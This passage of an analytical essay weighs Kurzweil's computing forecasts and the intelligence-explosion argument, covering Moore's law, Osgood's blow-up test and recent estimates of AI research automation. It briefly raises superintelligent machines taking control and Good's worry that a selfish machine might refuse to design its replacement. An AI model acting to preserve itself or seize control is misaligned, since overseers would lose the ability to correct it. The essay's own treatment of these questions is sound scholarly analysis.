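For 2000, the inner exponent is 1, so the outer exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, and 10^9.4 is about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023, the inner exponent is 1.23, and 3.4^1.23 is about 4.505. The outer exponent is therefore 6 × 4.505 − 11 = 16.03, which gives about 10^16 calculations per second. The last column below follows from the slope of the curve.

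| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
| 2026 | 10¹⁷ | 10 to 11 months |

The 2023 figure mattered to Kurzweil because he estimated the human brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He lowered this estimate to 10¹⁶ in 2005.

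Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card launched at $999 in January 2025, performs about 5.6 × 10¹³ ordinary 32-bit operations per second. Kurzweil's curve gives 5 × 10¹⁶ for that year, about 900 times as many. This comparison is a little unfair, because he specified in 2001 that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simpler calculations that neural networks need, which he thought were at least 100 times cheaper. Nvidia rates the card at 1.8 × 10¹⁵ for AI work, using four-bit numbers and skipping many of the zeros, but that is still too low by a factor of about 28. Kurzweil was also using the dollars of around 2000, and allowing for inflation nearly doubles the budget, but this doesn't close the gap. For 2026 the curve gives 10¹⁷, more than ten times what anything on sale for $1,000 can do.

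Kurzweil's own later figures show the same shortfall. *The Singularity Is Nearer* reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, but his curve implies about 220,000 times as much by 2023. The curve had already passed 11,200 in 2019, so by this measure actual progress was about four years behind it.

Four years is not much, and Kurzweil has always said that even large errors in his estimates would move his dates only slightly. The shape of the curve matters more. Growth by a factor of 11,200 in 18 years means doubling every 16 months, whereas in 2001 he had put the doubling time at a year and expected it to keep falling. His 2024 graph shows "a roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which indicates ordinary exponential growth without the second level of growth that the spending equation was meant to explain.

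*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, concludes that Kurzweil based the 2045 date largely on hardware trends and a guess about how much machine computation would disrupt society. In the questions and answers that accompany *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil says that the machine intelligence created in 2045 will be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence today. A figure like this follows once $1,000 buys as much computing as ten billion human brains, because a trillion dollars then buys a billion times that. Kurzweil's curve reaches this point around 2049. If we start from the 2025 card and double every 16 months, we reach it in the early 2070s.

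Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045 while greatly lowering the expansion of intelligence he expects by then. Forecasters may revise their targets, but if the date stays the same when the growth rate changes, the growth rate doesn't determine the date.

Two forecasts Kurzweil made in 2005 differ by a factor of 100 for almost the same date. The more cautious one, from which AI Impacts' reconstruction starts, is in his book of that year and puts 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s. In questions and answers from the same year, he predicted that $1,000 would buy a thousand times the power of a human brain by 2030, or 10¹⁹ calculations per second. At the present pace, the first forecast would be met in about 2033 and the second would be missed.

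### The forecast for 2029

Hardware has fallen behind Kurzweil's curve, but his best-known forecast about AI has held up much better. He told More that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who conversed with it in writing could not tell it from a person. He had just made a bet on this with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. He also expected human-level AI by then, which many critics in 2005 thought absurdly optimistic.

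By late 2026 it looks reasonable, and may even be slightly cautious. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) that people who chatted for five minutes with a language model and a human picked the model as the human 73 per cent of the time. Kapor's bet requires two-hour interviews, a much harder test. Machines also can't yet do everything a person can, especially manual work. Sarosiek objects that language models lack common sense and self-understanding, but the point about common sense gets harder to sustain as the models solve more kinds of problem.

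Kurzweil was less successful in predicting how this would happen. He told More that researchers had a "specific game plan" for the software of intelligence, which was to reverse-engineer the human brain. They had already modelled about two dozen of its several hundred regions, and he thought it conservative to expect the rest by 2029. In 2005 he moved his forecast for effective models of the whole brain up to the mid-2020s. Neuroscientists are nowhere near this. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion, and having a wiring diagram is still far from understanding what the wiring does.

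The AI of 2026 came instead from training large artificial neural networks on huge amounts of text, and then on tasks where a computer or a person could score the results. Early ideas about neurons influenced these networks, but nobody made them by copying regions of the brain. In 2001 Kurzweil did list another possible route, in which neural networks would learn to read on their own during the 2010s and people would then have them read all the world's literature. That is a fairly good description of how companies train language models.

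The table compares several forecasts he made in 2001 and 2005 with what happened.

| Forecast | Made in | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second around 2010 | 2005 | Japan's K computer did so in 2011 |
| Computers read and model documents on their own in the 2010s | 2001 | Nearly right; language models became good at it in the early 2020s |
| People overcome most major diseases and greatly slow ageing in the 2010s | 2005 | Did not happen |
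| $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2020 | 2005 | Had not happened by 2025 |
| Scientists have effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s | 2005 | Did not happen |
| Human-level AI by the end of the 2020s | 2005 | Undecided, but plausible |

Kurzweil's predictions were most accurate about computers and least accurate about biology. This record fits a narrower version of his law of accelerating returns than the one he announced in 2001, which covered "all of technology". By 2024 he was stating the law for information technologies.

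Some critics would score Kurzweil even lower. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* examines his prediction that computers would disappear by 2010. If he meant that they would be embedded in phones and tablets, he was right, but the magazine points out that many such devices were already popular in 2005. Sarosiek complains that the 2024 book doesn't satisfactorily explain the earlier misses.

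Kurzweil told More that reverse-engineering the brain was only one way to reach human-level AI, and that he used it to show that at least one way existed. The success of a different route tends to support him on this point, because the failure of one route is less likely to prevent an outcome that can be reached by several. But he also offered the exponential growth of brain science as a reason to trust the date, and this reason has failed even if the date turns out to be right. If human-level AI arrives on that date by another route, its arrival will be little evidence that the growth of brain science could predict it.

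### Choosing which curve to watch

Alexander Chislenko, a Russian-born AI researcher, thought people were too easily impressed by growth curves. In his contribution to Hanson's 1998 symposium, he recalled that futurists had first watched the world's population, which for a time grew even faster than exponentially. When that growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, then expansion into space, then computer memory and speed. He suspected that people always pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it looks most exciting then, and forget what excited them before.

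Chislenko thought that extending a trend without analysing its mechanism was "just a mental exercise". He had once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. (A boy who was a metre tall at four would get there before his sixteenth birthday.)

Kurzweil can answer the joke about the giraffe. He proposes a mechanism in which people use technology to improve technology, whereas children don't use their height to grow taller. He also has data from five technologies over a century, so he can't have picked computing merely because it was booming in 1998. Chislenko wrongly expected people to lose interest in computing power soon. The amount of computing power a dollar buys has since grown more than ten-thousandfold.

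But a subtler version of the worry about picking the best-looking curve remains. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s. Manufacturers then put more processors side by side, and later added circuits for the low-precision arithmetic that neural networks use. Each time, people who wanted to see exponential growth could switch to the quantity that was still growing. Kurzweil's curve switches to neural-network calculations in 2000. This may well be legitimate, because such calculations turned out to be just what AI needed. Still, part of the curve's smoothness comes from the choice of what to measure, and the long trend is less like a single natural process than it looks on the graph.

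Chislenko also doubted that computing power would turn into intelligence. If programmers could model a small insect now, he wrote, a machine with a million times the memory and speed would give them only "a lot of very fast insects". He thought they would also need better design methods. Kurzweil accepted in 2001 that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. Later experience supports Kurzweil more than Chislenko, since researchers who trained much larger networks often got new abilities as well as faster versions of old ones. But they also needed better designs and training methods, and a graph of computing per dollar does not show when anyone will invent those.

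### Was Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy?

Sandberg, writing for the same symposium, used population to make a different point from Chislenko's. The world's population had grown roughly exponentially for a long time, yet forecasters expected it to settle at around 11 billion. (The United Nations now projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.) Growth was expected to slow even though people had not run out of food, because parents wanted fewer children once they could expect them to survive and had pensions for their old age. Education and family planning helped them have fewer.

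Kurzweil usually replies to comparisons with biology by pointing to resources. In 2001 he wrote that rabbits in Australia multiply until they run out of food and space, but that technological evolution draws on its own increasing order and on human ingenuity, which are nearly unlimited. This doesn't answer Sandberg. Population growth slowed among people with plenty of resources because they came to want something else, so a trend can last for centuries and still depend on what people want.

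Sandberg thought that Moore's law might depend on people in a similar way. He attributed it to the industry's expectations, the spread of computers into new uses, and software that always needed more power. He then imagined that the next kind of chip was not ready in 2020 and arrived only in 2030. In the meantime the industry might lower its expectations and write more efficient software, or turn to large numbers of processors working in parallel. By 2030 there might be little need for the new chip. The industry turned to parallel processors sooner than in his example, but otherwise he described the next two decades rather well.

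Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and revised this to every two years in 1975. Randy Isaac, who headed basic science at IBM, called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals". If he is right, the law may have come true because people believed it. From the early 1990s the American Semiconductor Industry Association published roadmaps that set targets for up to fifteen years ahead, and an international version followed. The roadmaps covered everything from lenses to chemicals, and marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet.

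Such a roadmap could help make its own predictions come true. A lens maker won't spend heavily on a new lens unless chip companies will be ready to use it, and chip companies can't plan a new chip without the lens. If both believe the roadmap, both invest, and the parts are ready at the same time. Companies also knew that their rivals had read the roadmap, so they tried to reach each new generation first. In the late 1990s the industry was doing so about every two years, instead of the three the roadmap had allowed.

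But belief alone was not enough. The 2001 roadmap projected processor speeds above 10 gigahertz by 2010. The industry believed this and planned for it, but the chips got too hot, and desktop processors on sale in 2010 ran at under 4 gigahertz. In *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006), the management scholar Ethan Mollick argued that foreign competition played a critical role in maintaining the pace when chips were first becoming very dense. Kurzweil is also right that computing was improving long before Moore wrote about it, so the roadmaps can't explain the whole trend. The evidence suggests that physics allowed the improvement, competition and demand gave companies a reason to pursue it, and shared expectations made it unusually regular.

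The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of a chip required more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. This fits poorly with the law of accelerating returns, according to which each advance makes the next one easier. Better tools surely helped the researchers, but the problems got harder faster than the tools improved.

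Kurzweil's model can accommodate this if the exponent a is less than 1. Constant spending then produces slower than exponential growth. But if spending and the number of researchers grow exponentially, knowledge also grows exponentially, at a steady rate, with no second level of acceleration. A straight line on his 2024 graph represents this kind of growth. On this reading, the exponential comes largely from N, which he assumed would keep growing, and which depends on companies, investors and governments deciding to spend more.

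The trend is therefore bound to continue only if people keep making the decisions that sustain it. They probably will while computing is so profitable. But this is a prediction about what people will do, and a law of evolution gives no further reason to believe it.

Kurzweil gives a partial reply in the 2005 questions and answers. The laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of a gas very well, even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule in it. He argues that the progress of an industry is likewise predictable even when the fate of a single company isn't. This is a fair point about uncertainty, and his record on computing supports it. But the analogy is a poor guide to whether the trend could be stopped, because companies, unlike molecules, can coordinate. Chip companies met regularly to agree on what they would do next, and published the results.

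### Slow institutions and stones in the stream

Max More accepted most of the computing trend. He told Kurzweil that the double exponential might describe the development of new technologies "very well", but doubted that it described their effects. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone had all taken decades to change the world. Businesses had used computers for decades too, but he thought the effect on productivity became visible only in the mid-1990s, when companies reorganised around them. He had watched companies struggle with new software, and often they hadn't changed their employees' incentives to suit it.

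He expected such delays to make Kurzweil's forecasts overstate early progress and understate the last stage. Institutions and emotions would slow progress until people understood the brain well enough to alter both, and practice would then quickly catch up with technology. He guessed that the delay might be anywhere from two to twenty years.

Kurzweil replied that adoption was speeding up along with everything else, and showed More a chart of how long various inventions had taken to reach a quarter of the American population. Sandberg had drawn a similar conclusion from a similar graph in 1998. Swedes in the 1980s nicknamed the mobile phone *yuppienalle*, the yuppie's teddy bear, because only the rich carried one, but within about a decade it was an ordinary possession. Language models have spread faster still. In 2024 Kurzweil expected that tens of millions of people would have tried them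 by the time his book reached readers, and more than a billion people now use AI.

Kurzweil has the better argument about consumers. But More was mainly concerned with what happens after the purchase, and a chart of ownership can't settle that, because the firms in his examples had already bought the software. Another of More's examples supports his case better than either man expected. He described fuel cells as an invention that had waited decades and was only then about to make a major contribution to the energy supply. Kurzweil, who was involved with a company developing them, agreed that they were poised for rapid growth. Over twenty years later, their contribution is still tiny.

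None of this shows that the singularity is avoidable. Delays affect its date and speed, and More expected events to converge on Kurzweil's models eventually. Their deeper disagreement was about whether the slower parts of society hold back the faster ones. More thought they did, but Kurzweil denied it, arguing that farmers who plough with oxen have never slowed down Intel.

The farmers are a convenient example because they were never Intel's customers. Chip companies fund each new generation with earnings from the last and with money from investors who expect more. If the businesses that buy computing can't profit from it, both sources shrink, and a slow institution then holds back a fast technology. This happened on a modest scale in the telecommunications bust of the early 2000s. Computing recovered, as Kurzweil would have predicted, because people still had profitable uses for it.

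His comparison of obstacles to stones in a stream has a similar limitation. He applied it to restrictions on "fairly narrow developments", and it works quite well for these. Scientists who can't use one kind of cell will try another, and a ban in one country leaves scientists elsewhere free to continue. But a restriction can be bypassed only when there are alternatives, and the production of advanced chips now offers few. Only a few companies can make them, and they all depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. The governments of the places where these companies are based could obstruct the trend far more than a ban on therapeutic cloning obstructed biology.

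Kurzweil has conceded that the process could be stopped or slowed. In *Singularity Chat with Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil* (2002), an online question session held four months after the dialogue with More, he was asked whether a nuclear war could derail the arrival of thinking machines. He answered that it would take "a total disaster" to stop the process, which he considered possible but unlikely. He also said that a totalitarian government in control of technology "slows things down", while capitalism speeds them up by making companies compete. This implies that the pace of technology depends on how people organise their economies, a position much closer to More's "highly likely" than to a law of evolution.

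## The argument from self-improving machines

Kurzweil's trend continues only while people keep doing the research and paying for it. According to the argument from self-improving machines, an intelligence explosion must follow once machines do the research themselves. The singularity would then come from a feedback loop that hardly existed before the 2020s, so graphs of past progress cannot prove or refute the argument.

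Few defenders of the argument state all of its premises. There are four, followed by the conclusion:

1. People will build a machine that is at least as good as they are at designing machines.
2. That machine will be able to design a better one.
3. Its successors will be able to do the same, again and again, without the improvements getting smaller or slower.
4. The machines will use this ability.
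5. So there will be an intelligence explosion.

### Where Good, Vinge and Chalmers claim necessity

In 1965 Good called it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built within the twentieth century. He treated only the next step as inevitable, writing that once such a machine existed, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

His reason doesn't support so strong a claim. If people design a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it should be able to design one better than itself. That gives one more generation, but it doesn't follow that the tenth generation could design the eleventh as easily.

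Good had seen this problem earlier. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more to reach that of a baby, and a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger one. Good again used the word "unquestionably", and guessed that all this would happen by 1978. But he thought it only "odds on" that machine intelligence had no ceiling. He also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

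Vinge (1993) argued from speed. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people can try out ideas in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations faster still would speed up progress again, and Vinge saw "no reason" why that progress wouldn't include making more intelligent machines. His argument relies on an analogy with earlier speed-ups, and he also described how the next one might fail. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, hardware might level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. The result would be a golden age of powerful gadgets without runaway growth in machine intelligence.

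The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, put the argument in its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He then argues:

1. Absent defeaters, people will create AI within centuries.
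2. Within decades of that, again absent defeaters, AI+ will follow.
3. Within decades of AI+, on the same condition, someone or something will create AI++.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive within centuries.

Chalmers bases his case that AI will arrive partly on evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should manage it much faster. The move to AI+ requires a method of creating intelligence that people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning qualify because programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, whereas people can't produce more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. The move to AI++ rests on his "proportionality thesis", which claims that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent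 systems.

In an article on the website of Hughes's institute, the IEET, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci discussed a talk Chalmers gave on the argument. Pigliucci took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that might get in the way. On that reading, the conclusion would amount to saying that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it. Chalmers's published definition covers only things that stop intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a ban. If machines turn out to be unable to improve themselves further, the argument is wrong, because that inability isn't a defeater.

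So Chalmers claims that the singularity is inevitable if certain conditions hold, and some of those conditions depend on people's choices. Prinz (2013) accordingly concludes that AI++ is likely "but not quite inevitable". Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, since people or machines might decline to build the next generation or prevent others from doing so. He considers the reply that a single AI+ strongly motivated to build better machines would make the singularity inevitable. He grants that this may be right if such a machine comes first, but other machines might be able to stop one that comes later.

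### How difficulty can cancel speed

The argument depends heavily on the premise that improvements won't get slower, which is easy to overlook because better machines obviously help to build better machines. Suppose, for example, that each improvement doubles the speed of research and that the first takes a year.

If a machine takes a year to make its first improvement, each improvement doubles its speed, and all improvements are equally difficult, then the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and so on. Infinitely many improvements would fit into two years, because 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 2. Yudkowsky published an argument of this form in 1996, but his first step took two years, so his total was four.

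Now suppose that each improvement is twice as difficult as the last. The researchers also work twice as fast after each one, so every improvement takes a year. If the difficulty triples each time, the second improvement takes eighteen months and the tenth takes about 38 years.

| Difficulty compared with the previous improvement | Time for the tenth improvement | Time for all of them |
|---|---|---|
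| The same | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 1.5 times | 4 weeks | 4 years |
| 1.9 times | 7½ months | 20 years |
| 2 times | 1 year | Never finished |
| 3 times | 38 years | Never finished |

In every row, each machine helps to build the next and research keeps getting faster, but an explosion occurs only in the first three. Showing that machines can improve machines is therefore not enough to show that an explosion will occur.

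Improvements can also get smaller, which Chalmers thought was perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. In his illustration, a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. These gains compound, but intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it started.

### Moravec's equations and the exact condition

Kurzweil and Moravec met the same problem in algebra. In Kurzweil's basic model, computing power V is proportional to knowledge W, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, which gives an ordinary exponential. Moravec objected that this was too pessimistic. One invention might halve the calculations a task needs, while another doubles the number of circuits that fit in a given space. Independent inventions multiply each other's effects, so computing power should grow exponentially with knowledge. In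 the correspondence that Kurzweil shared in the dialogue by More and Kurzweil, Moravec proposed V = exp(W). Leaving out constants,

dW/dt = exp(W)

which has the solution

W = ln(−1/t), V = −1/t

Time here runs from negative values up to zero. V is 0.1 at t = −10, 1 at t = −1, and 10 at t = −0.1. V rises slowly for a long time, and around t = −1 people might mistake its growth for exponential, but at t = 0 it is infinite.

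Moravec soon agreed that this was too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Kurzweil then noticed that a small change to his own model also produced infinity. If spending on computers grows in proportion to knowledge too, total computing power is W², and

dW/dt = W²

Starting from W₀, the solution is W = W₀/(1 − W₀t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/W₀.

The two men therefore knew that V = W never reaches infinity and that V = W² does. Moravec called the cases between them "analytically hard to deal with" and assumed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast to compute.

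There is in fact a simple test, which bears the name of the American mathematician William Fogg Osgood, who published a closely related result in 1898. If knowledge grows at the rate f(W), then a small gain dW takes a time dW/f(W). Adding up these times gives the time it takes to reach infinity:

T = ∫ dW/f(W), from W₀ to ∞

A finite-time singularity occurs exactly when T is finite. The sum in the worked example is the same test, with separate steps instead of an integral.

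For f(W) = W^a, the test confirms Kurzweil's 2005 result that any exponent above 1 leads to infinity. Starting from W = 1, this happens at time T = 1/(a − 1), which is one unit of time for an exponent of 2, ten units for 1.1 and a hundred for 1.01. The boundary therefore lies far closer to V = W than to V = W². More exactly, it lies between W ln W, which fails the test, and W(ln W)², which passes. Moravec's guess about growth just short of a singularity was also wrong, because V = W ln W gives the double exponential W = exp(exp(t)), which is easy to compute and never becomes infinite.

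This mathematical result doesn't establish which function describes the world, and historical data would not easily settle the question. When knowledge has grown tenfold, its growth rate is unchanged if the exponent is 1 and has risen by only 12 per cent if it is 1.05. Few measurements of "knowledge" are precise enough to detect that difference, yet only the exponent of 1.05 implies that knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date.

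### The 1998 symposium

Hanson invited 34 people to a symposium on the argument. They included Good, Moravec, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but none of these four commented. The thirteen who did were Gregory Benford, Nick Bostrom, David Brin, Damien Broderick, Alexander Chislenko, Robin Hanson, Peter McCluskey, Max More, Michael Nielsen, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg, Damien Sullivan and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Vinge answered each of them and noted that people usually told him human-level AI was impossible, whereas this group mostly accepted that it was possible but doubted what he expected to happen next.

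Hanson attacked the idea that a more intelligent engineer must keep improving itself faster. The reasoning assumes that making itself 1 per cent smarter stays equally hard for the engineer, but people normally make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, so each extra year of schooling eventually adds less. Average IQ scores had risen a great deal over the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the design tasks got harder as the engineers got better. This case corresponds to the row of the table in which difficulty doubles each time.

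In the open discussion that followed, Hanson questioned Vinge's expectation that technology would become unimaginable within a few years of the first superhuman machine. Most people, he wrote, would accept that this could happen over a billion years. He also argued that history did not fit the idea that faster processors mean faster progress. Progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had then become vastly faster without much increase in economic growth.

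Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might still have been too small a part of the world's total brainpower to matter. In response, Hanson granted that if total computing power was what counted, and it kept growing at its usual pace after overtaking human brains, the economy might double every two years (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). That would be extraordinarily fast by any historical standard, but he still wasn't sure it was as fast as Vinge meant.

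Hanson also criticized Yudkowsky's series of shrinking doubling times. He argued that if more thinking shortened the doubling time of computers in proportion, then doubling the number of computer researchers next year should halve that time, which nobody expected. Yudkowsky answered that the series illustrated positive feedback and that he had never meant it as a technical argument. He gave another reason for his confidence: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." He was more cautious in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he studied how much further intelligence one gets by reinvesting intelligence and called the subject "An Open Problem".

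Sullivan pointed out that the loop was already running in 1998. Engineers used each chip to design the next one, and probably couldn't have done it without the earlier chip. Replacing the engineers was the obvious next step. "But would it be explosive, as opposed to exponential?" Sullivan asked. "I don't see why." The best answer to Sullivan is that people were still the slowest part of the loop. A chip can check a design in an hour, but an engineer may need a month to think of one. Removing the engineer could make the loop much faster, though for how long depends on the next slowest part.

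More's objection was about those other slow parts. He had "no doubt" that human-level AI would come eventually, but he didn't see why it would quickly produce anything much smarter. Human cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and hadn't done so. A very fast mind would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. To change the world, it would also need money and the cooperation of companies, people and other machines, most of them slower than itself. He thought enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and that their effects would be gradual, so the change would be a surge.

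The comparison with cognitive scientists is weaker than it looks, because a good scientist can't be copied ten thousand times the way software can. The point about waiting for experiments has held up much better, and sceptics still rely on it. More's point about cooperation concerns the speed of change outside the laboratory, and leaves open whether machine intelligence might explode while the rest of the economy adapts slowly.

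Nielsen, a physicist who worked on quantum computing, questioned whether machines more intelligent than people would take over and become what he called a "Dominant AI". He noted that very intelligent people often have no wish to rule, giving the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. Humans also share the planet with bacteria, which have a fair claim to be the dominant species, and superintelligent machines might likewise occupy some niche that people don't use. Vinge liked this idea and suggested that they might prefer the surface of a neutron star, but added that "second and third rate superhumans" could still be stuck here with us. Nielsen's objection shows that an intelligence explosion wouldn't settle who has control afterwards, but it doesn't bear on whether one will happen.

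Benford, a physicist and novelist, wrote in a single comment that every singularity "can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". Friction, for example, keeps a swing from going ever higher, no matter how long someone pushes it. Benford expected glitches, power failures and outraged humanity to provide similar resistance. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite, but thought the new minds would soon have their own infrastructure and wouldn't depend much on everyone else.

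Benford is right about the mathematics, but resistance prevents an explosion only if it is strong enough to slow growth early. In the equation dW/dt = W², knowledge, W, reaches infinity. Adding a resistive term, so that dW/dt = W² − εW³, removes the infinity however small ε is, because growth stops when W reaches 1/ε. But if ε is one millionth and W starts at 1, knowledge still grows a millionfold before it levels off.

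In his reply to More, Vinge imagined an essayist in 2050 explaining why the singularity had obviously never been possible. He offered the essayist "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware. If so, each thousandfold increase in computing power adds the same small amount to software's effectiveness, and large systems keep failing because they are too complex. Vinge didn't claim that this was true, but when he ranked the possibilities on the list, he put a very hard takeoff first and "no Singularity", for this reason, second.

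He also proposed a test. If programmers kept writing deterministic software line by line, he would bet on Murphy. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, the singularity was probably coming, and the most powerful systems might look more like animals within ten or fifteen years. In 2012, fourteen years later, a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field soon switched from writing rules by hand to training networks. By Vinge's test, this shift means the singularity is probably coming.

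### Thorstad's critique

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the fullest recent case against an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that the concept of general intelligence makes sense and that machines may approach the human level. He doubts only that machine intelligence would then keep growing at an accelerating rate through several orders of magnitude, as it would have to do to leave people far behind. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than anyone has offered.

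He uses an example from demography to warn against extrapolating growth curves. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. When that date passed last month, about 8.3 billion people were alive.

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the United States yielded more than forty new drugs. By the 2000s, it yielded less than one. He argues that the decline comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so replacing the people with machines wouldn't stop it. He also cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that sustaining Moore's law took ever more researchers between 1971 and 2014.

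The same finding can also support the case for an explosion. An eighteenfold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings. Chip density doubled about twenty times in the same period, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of density. Ideas did get harder to find, but chips improved far faster than the difficulty grew. If research effort had grown in proportion to chip density, progress would have accelerated sharply. Diminishing returns prevent an explosion only if they are steep enough. In the table, an explosion is still possible when each improvement is 1.9 times as hard as the last.

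Thorstad answers that ability doesn't grow in proportion to hardware. Transistor counts rose about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This is Murphy's Counterpoint supported by data, and it is Thorstad's best argument.

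Whether AI performance grows exponentially depends heavily on how it is measured, however. Chess and Go players use Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers had already warned that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another. Thorstad invited his opponents to supply a better measure that does grow exponentially, and one appeared a year later. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person. It reported that the length of tasks AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

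Thorstad is more convincing about Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers pointed out that the gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, but Turing produced the computer and the average person produced nothing of importance. As Thorstad says, this is a single observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. One case can't show that returns will hold up over a hundred generations.

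He accepts, however, that diminishing returns may not greatly hinder research that takes people "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what they know. Machines somewhat better than the best human scientists, working in very large numbers, might be that close, and they could transform the world without a sustained explosion. His critique is therefore a strong objection to the idea of AI that rapidly improves to the limits of physics, but a much weaker one to More's surge.

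### Measuring the loop in AI research

Since 2025, researchers have tried to estimate the exponent that Moravec and Kurzweil could only guess. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagine that AI systems take over all AI research while the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. They define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last.

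This is the equation dW/dt = W^r, with W now standing for accumulated research. Kurzweil's basic model is the case where r is 1, and his variant with growing spending is the case where r is 2. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden took 1.2 as their central estimate of r but allowed anything from 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling takes about 11 per cent less time than the one before if r is 1.2, but nearly three times as long if r is 0.4. They put the chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one at about 60 per cent, and the chance of fitting in more than ten at about 20 per cent.

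These models answer Thorstad's complaint about diminishing returns, since they include such returns and estimates of their size. But the estimates are very uncertain. The range for r extends from below 1 to above it, so even by these estimates there may be no explosion.

The main objection is More's point about waiting for experiments, applied to computing instead of laboratory work. AI researchers test an idea by training a model with it, which takes a lot of computing. If experiments account for half the time a project takes, then even infinitely fast thinkers would only double the pace. In a small example from May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write and test programs, had sped up one important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent. The AI had improved the process that makes it, but total training time fell by only 1 per cent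 because the calculation was a small part of that process.

Davidson replies that researchers who think faster can choose their experiments more carefully and run them on smaller models. This is plausible, but small experiments may miss the ideas that matter most. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), examined the standard estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale they could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the model.

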